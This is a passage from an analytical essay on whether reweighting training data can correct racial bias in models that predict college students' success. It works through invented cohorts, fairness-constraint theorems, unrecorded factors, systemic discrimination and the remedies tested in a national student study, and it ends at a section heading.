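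Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula that shows how the distortions combine. If a student in group B really has a chance *t* of success, the chance in the data is

(1 − ν)*t* / [*t* + *c*(1 − *t*)], where *c* = β_NEG / β_POS.

Missing failures make *c* smaller, which raises the recorded chance of success, while mislabeling lowers that chance. The weights depend only on the group's total, where the two effects can cancel even if they don't cancel for each student.

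An equal opportunity constraint does work in this case. The analyst considers only models with equal false negative rates in the two groups, measured on the distorted data, and chooses the one with the fewest errors. Both distortions affect successful students at random, so those still recorded as successes are a representative sample of all who succeeded. The best rule therefore has the same false negative rate in the distorted data as in reality, and it satisfies the constraint. A model that predicted failure for all of group B would have to do the same for group A, where the data are sound and doing so would cause many errors.

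Blum and Stangl proved that the constraint recovers the best rule if two conditions hold:

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β_POS(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_NEG] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β_NEG − ηβ_POS(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If the first condition fails, the constrained model predicts failure for everyone, and if the second fails, it predicts success for everyone. Both conditions hold for any size of group B in the counterexample, where there is no noise and half of the successes are mislabeled. If group B makes up at most a quarter of students, they hold for any noise below one-third, however severe the distortion. Sharma and Deshpande showed that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in this model. They also extended the result to noise that varies from student to student, as long as the base rates are equal.

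| Remedy | Successes missing | Successes recorded as failures | Both, and failures missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | works | works | can fail |
| Equal opportunity constraint | works under the conditions | works under the conditions | works under the conditions |
| Equalized odds constraint | works under the conditions | fails | fails |

A statistical parity constraint can fail even when the only problem is that successful students are missing from the data. In the first example, 42 percent of the students left in group B (50 of 120) are promising, compared with half of group A. The best rule therefore violates parity on the incomplete data, and the constraint excludes it. Weighting the data to parity and then training without a constraint avoids this problem.

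These results assume unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated training a model with an equalized odds constraint on data missing some of group B's successes. A fifth of the simulated people were in group B, and the noise was 40 percent. With 300 training records, the constrained model agreed with the best rule on 84 percent of test cases. Agreement rose to 94 percent with 3,000 records and 98 percent with 30,000. With 3,000 records, an unconstrained model did better if no more than a fifth of group B's successes were missing. Student data are less noisy, so a college might need fewer records.

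More data does not help the constrained model if the base rates differ between groups. In one simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, the best rule predicted success for 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, and 40 percent of group B's successes were missing. The constrained model agreed with the best rule on only 42 percent of group B, less than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Weights with a known β do not have this weakness.

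### Two colleges with the same records

Few colleges would know β. Two colleges could have the same records as the invented cohort used earlier, with 576 successes among 800 White students and 112 among 200 Black students. At the first, 224 Black students succeeded, but a random half of them are missing from the data. At the second, no students are missing.

| | First college | Second college |
|---|---|---|
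| Black successes in the records | 112 | 112 |
| Black failures in the records | 88 | 88 |
| Black students who really succeeded | 224 | 112 |
| Real success rate of Black students | 72% | 56% |
| Correct weight for a Black success | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that each college's records include 35 Black students with similar grades and credits, of whom 15 succeeded and 20 failed. Without weights, a model that includes race gives such students a score of 43 percent. With a weight of 2 on each success, it gives them 60 percent. At the first college, 30 such students actually succeeded and 20 failed, so 60 percent is correct. At the second, the correct figure is 43 percent, and the weight wrongly doubles every Black student's predicted odds of success.

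Any method that uses only these records must produce the same weights for both colleges. Favier and colleagues proved that any gap in recorded success between two groups could arise from equal success rates through some pattern of missing records. An analyst who believes the groups succeed equally can therefore always attribute the gap to missing records, and the data can't disprove this. Held-back test data have the same gaps as the training data, so the unweighted model's scores would match them better at both colleges, even though those scores are wrong at the first.

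The standard formula isn't quite right even for the first college. Favier and colleagues show that it exactly reverses a loss of records only if the loss left the overall success rate unchanged. At the first college, the loss lowered that rate from 72 to 68.8 percent. The formula therefore multiplies Black students' odds by 1.73 instead of 2, and it lowers White students' odds, although their records are complete. Everyone's odds come out about 14 percent too low, so a student with a real chance of 60 percent gets a score of about 56 percent. The comparison between the groups is nearly right, but an analyst who knew that half of Black students' successes were missing should give the remaining ones a weight of 2 and leave White students' records unweighted.

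The successful students missing from the data must also be missing at random. Suppose that 170 of the first college's 312 Black students had high grades and 150 of them succeeded, while 74 of the 142 with lower grades succeeded. If all 112 missing students had high grades, a weight of 2 would still give the correct total number of successes for the group. But the model would give students with high grades a score of 79 percent, when their real chance is 88 percent, and those with lower grades 69 percent, when their real chance is 52 percent.

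### Experiments with deliberate distortion

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about which records are missing by removing some themselves. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, did this with four real datasets and one synthetic one. The real datasets, none of which came from colleges, covered 41,000 bank customers, 6,000 criminal defendants, 1,000 loan applicants and the incomes of 45,000 people. The synthetic one had 20,000 training examples.

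The experiments distorted only the training data and tested models on the original data. One set kept between 10 and 100 percent of the disadvantaged group's favorable outcomes and independently varied the share of unfavorable outcomes over the same range, giving 100 combinations. Another ten settings relabeled between 0 and 90 percent of the group's favorable outcomes as unfavorable. All experiments were repeated five times and compared nine fairness methods with ordinary models.

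Many of the methods became less accurate and less fair as the distortion grew. Three stayed stable: standard reweighting, an adaptive version of reweighting, and exponentiated gradient, which trains a model under a fairness constraint. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) introduced the adaptive version, which assumes that a biased process has altered outcomes that were originally correct. In the data on defendants, adaptive reweighting and exponentiated gradient left smaller gaps in error rates than standard reweighting did. Ordinary logistic regression was also relatively stable and often fairer than many of the methods meant to improve fairness.

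Standard reweighting gives stable results when records are missing, but this stability doesn't show that the results are correct. The formula always sets the group's success rate equal to the overall rate, so the weighted data and the resulting model are much the same whether 10 or 100 percent of the group's successes remain. It equalizes the rates even when no records are missing, which is the second college's problem.

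Sharma and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error of a reweighted model. With unlimited data, the limit is 16/α³ times the lowest possible error, where α is the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome divided by the size of the largest. Even if all four combinations were the same size, the limit would be 16 times that error. If the best possible student model were wrong 23 percent of the time, the limit would be 368 percent. Error can't exceed 100 percent anyway, so colleges can't rely on the theorem in practice.

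Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran similar tests on seven datasets, but removed members of the disadvantaged group regardless of outcome. This shrinks the group but leaves its success rate about the same, and it usually made little difference. In census data on income, an ordinary logistic regression correctly identified high earners 8 percentage points more often among men than among women. After the researchers removed 80 percent of the women from the training data, the gap was 9 points. When they instead relabeled 20 percent of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap was 21 points, and when they relabeled 80 percent, it was 52.

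Relabeling had much weaker effects in two datasets where the other inputs revealed little about group membership. Even so, these results suggest that a college should worry more about incorrect outcomes in its data than about having few minority students, unless their numbers are very small.

Favier and colleagues tested reweighting on synthetic data where both groups really succeeded at the same rate. When they removed records selectively, which is the problem reweighting should fix, the method did worse than their theory predicted. They suspect the cause was their random forest, which may respond less to weights than other models do. That would fit the evidence on forests with very small leaves.

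### Are successes missing from college records?

Successful students are most plausibly missing from a college's data because they transferred and graduated elsewhere. Among students who entered US colleges in 2017, 51.4 percent completed a credential where they started within six years, and another 10.8 percent did so elsewhere, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center (2023). A typical college that looked only at its own records would therefore miss about a sixth of the students who completed a credential. For students who started at public two-year colleges, the figures were 32.7 and 10.7 percent, so a typical one would miss about a quarter.

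How this affects a model depends on how the analyst handles transfers. Of 1,000 students who start at a typical community college, about 434 complete, including 107 who do so elsewhere. If the analyst drops those 107 from the data, the recorded success rate is 37 percent instead of 43, and the correct weight for each remaining success is 1.33. If the analyst counts them as failures, the recorded rate is 33 percent, and each remaining success needs a weight of 1.58 to restore the real odds. The weight of 1.33 works only if students who transfer resemble those who stay, which is doubtful because students with strong records may find it easier to transfer to a four-year college. If the college can find out where its former students graduated, it can correct the outcomes directly instead of using weights.

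Transfers justify different weights for different groups only if they hide a larger share of one group's successes. Suppose a college leaves 25 percent of its Black graduates and 15 percent of its White ones out of the data. The correct weights would then raise Black students' odds by a factor of 1.13 relative to White students' odds. In the invented cohort, the standard formula raises them by a factor of 2. That would be correct only if transfers hid about half of the Black graduates and none of the White ones, which seems unlikely.

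Transfers also cannot explain the national gap in completion rates, because the Clearinghouse counts credentials from any US institution, including those earned after a transfer (The EDU Ledger, *College Completion Rates Hold Steady as Pandemic-Era Students Reach Six-Year Mark*). Its six-year completion rates for students who entered college in fall 2019 were 44.0 percent for Black students, 50.5 percent for Hispanic students, 69.0 percent for White students and 75.7 percent for Asian students (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, *An Update on the Racial Gap in Six-Year College Completion Rates*, 2025).

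Some credentials may still be missing from the national data. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center reported that better matching of student records caused unusually large changes in its rates between 2012 and 2013. But missing credentials alone could explain the gap between Black and White students only if the data omitted about 65 percent of the Black students who completed and none of the White students who did. The national base rates are therefore almost certainly unequal, and a college that infers β by assuming equal rates will probably make its weights too large.

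## Why can weights not correct for discrimination that the data do not record?

Reweighting adds no information about the students in the training data. If discrimination lowered some students' chances and the records do not show whose, the weights adjust the scores of harmed and unharmed students by the same factor. A single weight could undo the losses in the previous section because they affected a group's successful students at random, but discrimination rarely affects students that evenly.

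### Four routes into the data

Discrimination can make students less likely to succeed. Gándara and colleagues cite research by Weathers and Sosina on how racial gaps in school funding follow the level of segregation, and other work on how barriers to building wealth leave families less able to pay for college. If a student drops out because she runs out of money, the college's record of her dropping out is accurate, and the data are not missing a success.

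The inputs can also mean different things for different groups. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) gives the example of verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test. Santelices and Wilson found that these questions work differently for African American test-takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. If the test understated every Black student's ability by the same amount, a model that includes race could correct for this without weights, by learning from the outcomes that Black students do better than their scores suggest. Correction is harder if the scores are much less accurate for some Black students than for others, because the model then cannot identify which scores are unreliable.

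Some outcomes, such as passing a course, depend on a person's judgment. Gándara and colleagues, citing Gershenson and Papageorge, list racial bias among teachers as one barrier to success, and a biased grader can fail a student who deserved to pass. A model trained to predict course completion will then partly predict the graders' behavior. If graders fail deserving students at random, weights can repair the yes-or-no predictions, as Blum and Stangl showed. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* offers a broader guarantee, provided the analyst has the appropriate weights. But a grader might mark down only the students who write in a nonstandard dialect. If the data do not record dialect, those students would get the same weights as classmates with the same records.

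Finally, discrimination affects who reaches college. Gándara and colleagues cite Oakes's work on tracking, the practice of sorting schoolchildren into more and less demanding courses. Their own data cover only students who attended a four-year college, so anyone whom tracking kept out is absent. These people have no college outcome, so they are not missing successes in the earlier sense. A single decision to place a child in a low track may also lead the child to learn less, get a lower test score and never apply to college.

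### What a model learns when a factor is unrecorded

Let *x* be everything the college records about a student, *g* the student's group and *u* a factor that affects success but is not in the data. For example, *u* might be whether a student has to work full time to pay the fees. The most a model can learn about students with record *x* is their average chance of success,

P(success | *x*, *g*) = Σ P(*u* | *x*, *g*) × P(success | *x*, *g*, *u*),

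where the sum runs over the values of *u*. The weights depend on group and outcome but not on *u*, so they come outside the sum and multiply the odds of this average by the group's usual factor. Two sets of students with the same average get the same weighted score, even if everyone in one set has an even chance and the other is a mixture of near-certain graduates and near-certain dropouts.

Suppose 200 Black students in the invented cohort have identical records. Half don't need to work and have an 80 percent chance of success, while the other half work full time and have a 30 percent chance. The model gives all 200 a score of 55 percent, and the cohort's weights then multiply their predicted odds by 1.73.

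| Students | Real chance | Score without weights | Score with weights | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who don't need to work | 80% | 55% | 68% | 3.27 |
| 100 who work full time | 30% | 55% | 68% | 0.35 |

Without weights, the score differs from each student's real chance by 25 points. With weights, it is off by 12 points for one half and 38 for the other. The average error is unchanged, but the average squared error rises from 625 to about 790. A single multiplier could make the score right for both halves only if their real chances were the same, in which case *u* would make no difference.

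A slightly weaker record shows the effect on yes-or-no predictions more clearly. Suppose another 200 Black students share such a record. Half have a 70 percent chance of success and half have a 20 percent chance, so 90 of them succeed. Their score is 45 percent without weights and 59 percent with them.

| Model | Correct predictions | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 110 of 200 | 100% | 0% |
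| With weights | 90 of 200 | 0% | 100% |
| With *u* recorded, no weights | 150 of 200 | 22% | 27% |

The weights replace one kind of error with the other. A model that included *u* would make far fewer errors overall, because it could distinguish the half who will probably succeed from the half who probably won't.

Every other way of altering the training data, such as resampling or relabeling, has the same limit, because a model that uses only students' records makes the same prediction for students with identical records. Kamiran and Calders objected that the bank in their mortgage example would judge applicants by what is true of minorities on average. Weights that depend on group usually favor the minority, but they have a similar flaw, because they adjust each student's score by a group average that may not apply to that student.

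An analyst can sometimes infer an unrecorded factor from its effects on the recorded data. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a university that predicts academic success to award scholarships. A student from a poor family who earns a high test score has often overcome obstacles to do so. The score may therefore reflect resilience, which predicts success but is not recorded. The paper's method adds a hidden variable to the model and estimates it from its apparent effects on the recorded ones. This works only if the recorded variables contain enough information to determine the hidden one, much as solving for several unknowns takes several equations.

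The method also assumes that the hidden variable is independent of the sensitive attribute, which in this example is family background. That assumption may be reasonable for resilience, but it cannot hold for discrimination, which by definition affects one group more than another. So the method is better suited to finding overlooked talent than to identifying which students suffered discrimination.

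### Why some error gaps do not close

The same argument applies to gaps in error rates between groups. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error into three parts. To define them, they imagined fitting the same kind of model to many random training sets and taking the majority prediction for each record.

- Noise, as before, is the error of the best possible prediction for each record.
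- Bias, in this technical sense, is the error that arises when the majority prediction differs from the best possible one, for example because the model is too simple to fit the group's pattern.
- Variance is the error that arises when the prediction from one training set differs from the majority prediction.

The gap between two groups is then

gap = |(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|,

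where *N*, *B* and *V* are the average noise, bias and variance in each group. For yes-or-no predictions, the averages include some changes of sign, because a chance departure from a wrong majority prediction makes it right. The same split works for overall error, false negative rates and false positive rates.

A group's small share of the data mainly increases variance, which more records would reduce. Unrecorded factors add noise, which Chen and colleagues describe as the effect of unobserved variables. They proved that if two groups differ in noise, no model can close the gap between them on average without more information or more bias or variance than the best possible model. This is because the best possible model has no bias or variance, so its gap is the difference in noise. Any other model built on the same records can cancel that difference only by adding bias or variance for at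 least one group.

Suppose a college has the 200 Black students whose chances are 70 and 20 percent, and 200 White students with the same mix of chances. Parents' income, which the college records, shows which White students have to work but not which Black students do. The best possible model is wrong about 50 of the White students (25 percent) and 90 of the Black students (45 percent), and the whole 20-point gap is noise. If these 400 students were the entire dataset, the standard formula would give each of them a weight of 1, because 90 students in each group succeeded, so reweighting would not change the gap. The college could close it by finding out which Black students have to work, which would bring both error rates to 25 percent, or by ignoring parents' income, which would bring both to 45 percent.

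Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from clinical notes. Black and Hispanic patients died at nearly the same rate (10.9 and 10.3 percent), so weights based on death rates would be nearly the same for both groups. But the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups.

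In census data on income, a model wrongly predicted a low income for 41 percent of high-earning women in executive or managerial jobs, compared with 16 percent of high-earning men in those jobs. In other jobs, the error rates were 54 percent for women and 46 percent for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that recording more detail about managerial jobs could help.

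They also argue that most fairness methods exchange a difference in noise for a difference in bias or variance, and that this makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more. Reweighting makes this exchange when it moves scores away from the best prediction for each record, but colleges could often measure more. Gándara and colleagues name three possible reasons why models are less accurate for minority students: more errors in their data, missing variables that matter more for them, and too few successful minority students in the training data, which is the problem reweighting is meant to address.

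Analysts can only roughly estimate the noise part of the split when the records contain many variables, and their estimates depend on assumptions about the data. They also calculate the split as if the recorded outcomes were correct, so the effects of biased grading could appear in any of the three parts or in none.

### Discrimination that built the record

Economists have usually looked for discrimination by comparing how people with the same record are treated. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, argue that this comparison misses any discrimination that shaped the record itself. They define direct discrimination as different treatment of people with the same record, and total discrimination as different treatment of people who are equally qualified. Systemic discrimination is the part of total discrimination that comes from decisions made elsewhere.

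The main legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. The rule applied equally to Black and White workers, but it kept out Black workers who could do the jobs and lacked a diploma partly because of discrimination in secondary schools. The Court found the rule discriminatory, although a comparison of workers with the same education would not have shown any discrimination.

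Bohren and colleagues distinguish two sources of systemic discrimination, which correspond to the first two routes above. The discrimination is informational when equally able people have different records, or when the records are less informative about one group than another. It is technological when earlier discrimination has changed ability itself, for example by denying people schooling or experience.

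One of their experiments measured how much discrimination a comparison of similar records would miss. Hiring managers rated three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale of 1 to 10. The first set had typically White names and the work experience White applicants tend to have. The second had typically Black names and the same experience. The third had typically Black names and less experience, to reflect the effect of hiring discrimination that an earlier study had documented.

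The managers rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the White résumés. When Black and White résumés showed the same experience, the difference in ratings was small and not statistically significant. Nearly all the discrimination therefore came from the work histories, even though the researchers had told the managers how the earlier discrimination had produced those histories.

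A success prediction model that leaves out race is in much the same position as these managers, except that it has no information about the discrimination. Reweighting would not correct this, because the data do not show which Black applicants lost a job to discrimination.

Discrimination can affect people's behavior even before it happens, if they expect it. In another experiment, two companies paid participants according to a noisy measure of their effort, and one company paid members of one group less for the same effort. Participants who expected this worked less, so they also earned less from the company that treated everyone equally. That company's records would show a real difference in effort but not its cause.

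Bohren and colleagues stress that any measure of discrimination depends on who counts as equally qualified. If this means people with the same record, systemic discrimination disappears by definition. If everyone counts as equally qualified from the start, the whole gap between the groups is discrimination. The standard weights remove the whole gap in the training data, so a college that presents them as a correction for discrimination relies on the second definition, usually without saying so.

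### When biased selection favors the group it harmed

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, showed that discrimination in admissions can make a model's predictions more favorable to the group it excludes. They call this bias reversal.

Suppose Black and White applicants have identical records, but their interviews reveal something that the data do not contain. In each group, equal numbers have a 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent chance of success, so the average is 60 percent. Admissions officers admit White applicants with a chance of at least 50 percent but require at least 70 percent from Black applicants. The admitted White students then have an average chance of 70 percent, and the admitted Black students 80 percent. A model trained on the admitted students and given the applicants' race will score Black applicants with this record 10 points higher than White applicants. If the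 officers had applied the 50 percent threshold to both groups, both would have scored 70.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Admitted students have a higher average chance of success than everyone with the same record, because they also passed the interview. A higher bar for one group makes this difference larger for that group. The difference inflates the scores of both groups of applicants, whose real average is 60 percent. As the officers become more biased, the predictions therefore favor the excluded group more but become less accurate.

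Applying the standard formula to these students would make matters worse. With 100 applicants of each kind in each group, 210 of 300 admitted White students (70 percent) and 160 of 200 admitted Black students (80 percent) would succeed. The formula would move both groups to the overall rate of 74 percent, lowering the scores of the Black students even though they had to meet a higher standard for admission.

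In the national data that Gándara and colleagues used, Black students graduated less often than White students. Either this kind of selection is weak, or other forms of discrimination and disadvantage outweigh it. If colleges do hold Black applicants to a higher standard, the graduation gap among enrolled students is smaller than it would be if colleges had judged all applicants by the same standard.

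Bias reversal occurs only if the officers use information that the data lack and apply a higher bar to one group. The analyst must also train the model only on students whose outcomes are known and correctly recorded. A model that predicts admission decisions or counts rejected applicants as failures will inherit the officers' bias. Rambachan and Roth note that affirmative action could have the reverse effect, because a lower bar for a group makes its admitted members look weaker on average. If the model leaves out race, the gap can move in either direction.

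Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on New York police data on more than 350,000 pedestrians searched between 2008 and 2013. They discarded some of the searches to imitate different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians. Bias here meant a lower threshold for searching someone, so with more bias, the data included more low-risk Black pedestrians. As the bias increased, the model placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. This is a simulation in a different field, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in colleges. But it shows that we can't assume discrimination always lowers a group's recorded success rate, and the weights depend only on that rate.

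### The just-world defense

A supporter of reweighting could accept all this and reply that the weighted data are meant to describe the students a just society would have produced, not today's students. The supporter could add that a college should not penalize people for the effects of injustice they have suffered.

Friedler and colleagues set out the assumptions behind this reply. They distinguish the qualities a college would like to judge, such as potential or persistence, from the imperfect measures it has. Since nobody can observe the qualities directly, the college has to make an assumption about them. It can assume that the measures are accurate ("what you see is what you get"), or that the groups have essentially the same qualities and any difference in the measures is a distortion ("we're all equal"). *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*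 points out that the two assumptions contradict each other whenever the recorded outcomes differ between groups.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. A college may accept that the groups now differ in preparation but decide to treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside students' control. Friedler and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same whether the assumption is factual or moral. They describe methods that change the training data as attempts to rebuild a "hypothesized reality" in which the groups are equal. They also show that a wrong assumption leads to discrimination. Equalizing results discriminates against members of the group that does better if the groups do differ in the qualities that matter, and leaving the measures alone discriminates against the other group if the groups are equal and the measures are distorted.

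Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, make the strongest recent case for this approach. They define a fair world as one in which race or gender has no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. Base rates in that world are equal across groups, so calibration no longer conflicts with equal error rates. Accuracy no longer conflicts with fairness, because a model that is less accurate on today's records can be more accurate in the fair world.

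But Leininger and colleagues justify equal base rates only by presuming that the real gaps are entirely due to historical discrimination and biased data collection. Their methods also need a causal diagram that shows how group membership affects each variable, and assume that it omits no important common cause. The methods then change people's recorded characteristics to what the diagram implies they would have been. Reweighting uses no causal diagram and leaves grades and test scores as recorded, changing only their proportions in the data.

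The defense does support a college that wants to distribute scholarships, places or other valuable things without penalizing students for injustice. That is a choice about values, which better data would not settle. But the defense does not show that the standard weights describe a just world. Suppose that half of the 200 Black students who score 55 percent have to work only because discrimination kept their families poor. In a just world, all 200 would have an 80 percent chance, but the weights give them 68 percent. The weights also give 68 percent to any other Black students who score 55 percent, including those who would still have a 55 percent chance in a just world because discrimination did not affect their chances. Favier and colleagues similarly argue that restoring the right balance between groups in biased medical records is not enough, because correcting the wrong patients' records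 can move the data even further from the fair world.

The overall success rate that the formula produces is arbitrary too. In the invented cohort, the formula sets both groups' rate to 68.8 percent, below the 72 percent that White students already achieve. If half the cohort were Black and each group's original success rate stayed the same, the target would be 64 percent. It is hard to see why a just world should contain fewer graduates because the college enrolled more Black students. The overall rate doesn't matter if a college only ranks applicants for a fixed number of places, but it does if the college compares each score with a fixed cut-off.

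The defense is weakest for early warning systems, which are meant to find students who need help now. Among the Black students who scored 45 percent, 100 had only a 20 percent chance of success. Before reweighting, an adviser who contacts every student scoring below 50 percent would contact them. After reweighting, they score 59 percent and the adviser would no longer contact them, although they still have to work full time to pay their fees.

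## What happened when reweighting was tried on student data?

Reweighting has helped more in some trials on student data than in others. In a national sample of US students, it barely changed the racial gaps in a random forest's predictions. In a small set of mathematics grades, it removed most of the gap between male and female students in another random forest's predictions. Other researchers duplicated student records or generated artificial ones, with results ranging from nearly equal error rates to wider gaps than before. The trials differ in how large the original gap was, how good the model was, what the researchers balanced and how they measured fairness.

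### A national sample of US students

The national sample comes from the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, a US government survey that followed students who were in tenth grade that year. Gándara and colleagues had data on 15,244 students and studied those who went on to a four-year college. For their main results, they also dropped everyone with missing data, but they do not report in the article how many students remained.

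The researchers fitted four models: logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates the two outcomes by the widest margin. For each of the 30 random splits, they chose each model's settings, such as tree depth, by repeatedly fitting the model to four-fifths of the training data and checking it on the other fifth. All four were about 77 percent accurate. The most detailed figures are for the random forest before any remedy was applied.

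| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

Among students who earned a degree, the model wrongly predicted failure (a false negative) for 19 percent of Black students and 12 percent of White students, a gap of 7 points. Among those who did not earn one, it wrongly predicted success (a false positive) for 33 percent of Black students and 65 percent of White students, a gap of 32 points. The gap in false positives is more than four times as large as the gap in false negatives, but public discussion of the study has mostly focused on the false negatives.

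The first two columns show where the disparity comes from. The predicted share of students earning degrees was 12 points too high for White students and 16 points too high for Asian students. It was roughly right for Black students, at 4 points too high, and for Hispanic students, at 2 points too low. A cut-off tends to produce this pattern because when most of a group's scores are somewhat above 50 percent, the model predicts success for nearly everyone in the group, including many who will fail.

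The press release for the study, AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024), quotes Gándara as saying that the models make more errors for Black and Hispanic students. That is true of students who succeeded but doesn't seem to be true overall. Combining the error rates with the completion rates gives an overall error rate for the random forest of roughly 27 percent for White students, 25 percent for Black students and 24 percent for Hispanic and Asian students.

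Gándara and Anahideh later published slightly different error rates, which put Black students at about 28 percent and White students at 26. Either way, the total number of errors is similar and the main difference is in their direction. (The press release also calls the 33 and 28 percent in the last column false negative rates, which they are not.)

### The four remedies

Gándara and colleagues knew of only one earlier test of remedies for racial bias in predictions of college success, and it did not include reweighting. They compared four remedies, the first of which was reweighting with the standard formula.

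The disparate impact remover changes the inputs rather than the weights. If one group has lower test scores, for example, the method moves both groups' scores toward a common distribution while keeping the order of students within each group. Afterward, it is much harder to infer a student's group from a test score. Gándara and colleagues mention native language and family composition as inputs the method altered this way.

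Exponentiated gradient reduction is an in-processing method, meaning that it builds a fairness condition into the fitting of the model. It fits the model, checks how far the predictions violate the condition, changes the weights on the training examples to reduce the violation, and repeats until the predictions come close to meeting the condition. It is therefore also a kind of reweighting, though the standard formula sets the weights only once, from group sizes and success rates, without using the predictions.

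The meta fair classifier is also an in-processing method. The analyst gives it one or more fairness measures, and it searches for the best model that keeps those measures within set limits. Gándara and colleagues describe it as a secondary model that learns to correct the biases in the primary model's predictions.

The software for all four methods accepts only two groups. Gándara and colleagues combined White and Asian students into a "privileged" group and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into an "unprivileged" one. They applied the methods to these two groups, then measured the results for each racial group separately.

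### What the remedies did

Reweighting was "minimally effective" with the random forest. It reduced accuracy only slightly, as did the disparate impact remover and exponentiated gradient reduction, which lowered it by no more than 1 or 2 percent.

The disparate impact remover reduced the gaps for every minority group, most noticeably for Black students. It also reduced the share of successful minority students who the model predicted would fail. It did not fully achieve statistical parity for the separate groups, and Asian students kept much of their advantage.

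Exponentiated gradient reduction did best. It narrowed but didn't close the gaps on all four fairness measures for both Black and Hispanic students, and it helped Hispanic students more. This method also works by changing weights, so its success suggests that weights can change a random forest's predictions, even though one particular set of weights, calculated in advance, failed.

Gándara and Anahideh later wrote that in-processing had cut the false negative rate for Hispanic students from 21 percent to about 2, but they did not give the resulting false positive rate. Out of 100 Hispanic students, 63 succeeded, so the change would correct about 12 predictions. If accuracy for Hispanic students stayed the same, the model would have to wrongly predict success for 12 more of the 37 who did not succeed. Their false positive rate would then rise from 28 percent to about 61, close to the rate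 for White students. That would make treatment much more equal, but an early warning system would miss many more Hispanic students who needed help.

Reweighting worked better with logistic regression and the support vector machine than with the decision tree and the random forest, while the disparate impact remover showed the opposite pattern. Many forests have leaves in which every training student had the same outcome, and weights can't change what such a leaf predicts. This is a likelier reason for the reweighting results than the one Gándara and colleagues suggest, that weights make it easier to separate the outcomes with a straight line, because weights don't change any student's inputs. The two linear models also started with especially large parity gaps for Black students, so reweighting had more to correct.

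Gándara and colleagues concluded from the weak result with the random forest that having too few successful minority students to learn from "is not a key source of bias" in such models, and that giving these students more influence "is not enough" for an analyst who wants to reduce unfairness. The trial supports the second conclusion much more directly than the first, which is a claim about causes.

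### Doubts about the national study

The most puzzling result is the meta fair classifier's accuracy gain of 10 to 17 points, which would raise accuracy from about 77 percent to between 87 and 94 percent. A fairness condition normally leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it, because it rules out some models that an ordinary fit could choose. Four different types of model, all carefully tuned, had reached about the same accuracy with these inputs, so it would be surprising if much higher accuracy were possible.

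The article does not explain this result. The method may have found a pattern that the other four missed. More worryingly, information about the test students' outcomes may have leaked into the fitting, or the software may have scored this method's predictions differently.

The meta fair classifier's accuracy gain may also explain its fairness results. The classifier narrowed the gaps in error rates for Black and Hispanic students but did not improve statistical parity. A much more accurate model would tend to narrow those gaps even without a fairness condition, because it makes fewer errors. It would not produce parity, because the share of students who earned degrees was 16 points higher among White students than among Black students. Until someone explains the gain, this method's results are weak evidence that fairness conditions work better than weights. The main evidence for in-processing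 comes from exponentiated gradient reduction.

Combining the groups probably weakened reweighting for Black students. Suppose 61 percent of the combined minority group and 69 percent of all students earned degrees. The standard formula would multiply the odds of success by 1.42 for every Black, Hispanic and multiracial student. Separate weights would multiply the odds by about 1.75 for Black students and 1.3 for Hispanic students.

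In a logistic regression that includes race, the combined weights would have the same effect as lowering the cut-off for minority students from 50 to 41 percent. Black students' own weights would lower their cut-off to 36 percent. Under the combined weights, Black students with scores between 36 and 41 percent would therefore still be predicted to fail.

The main article shows results under the remedies only for the random forest, where reweighting did worse than in the linear models. The other models' results are in an appendix. A reader who saw only the logistic regression results might have viewed reweighting more favorably. The main text shows the effect only in box plots, without numbers, so it is hard to say how small "minimally effective" is.

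Finally, these students were due to finish high school in 2004, and the data cover degrees they had earned by about 2012. Colleges now use different data, including records of activity in online course systems, and their students have changed. These changes matter more for the error rates than for the comparison between remedies, because the weights are calculated the same way for any cohort. But the size of the effect depends on how many students have scores near the cut-off, and newer inputs could change that number.

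### A larger effect on mathematics grades

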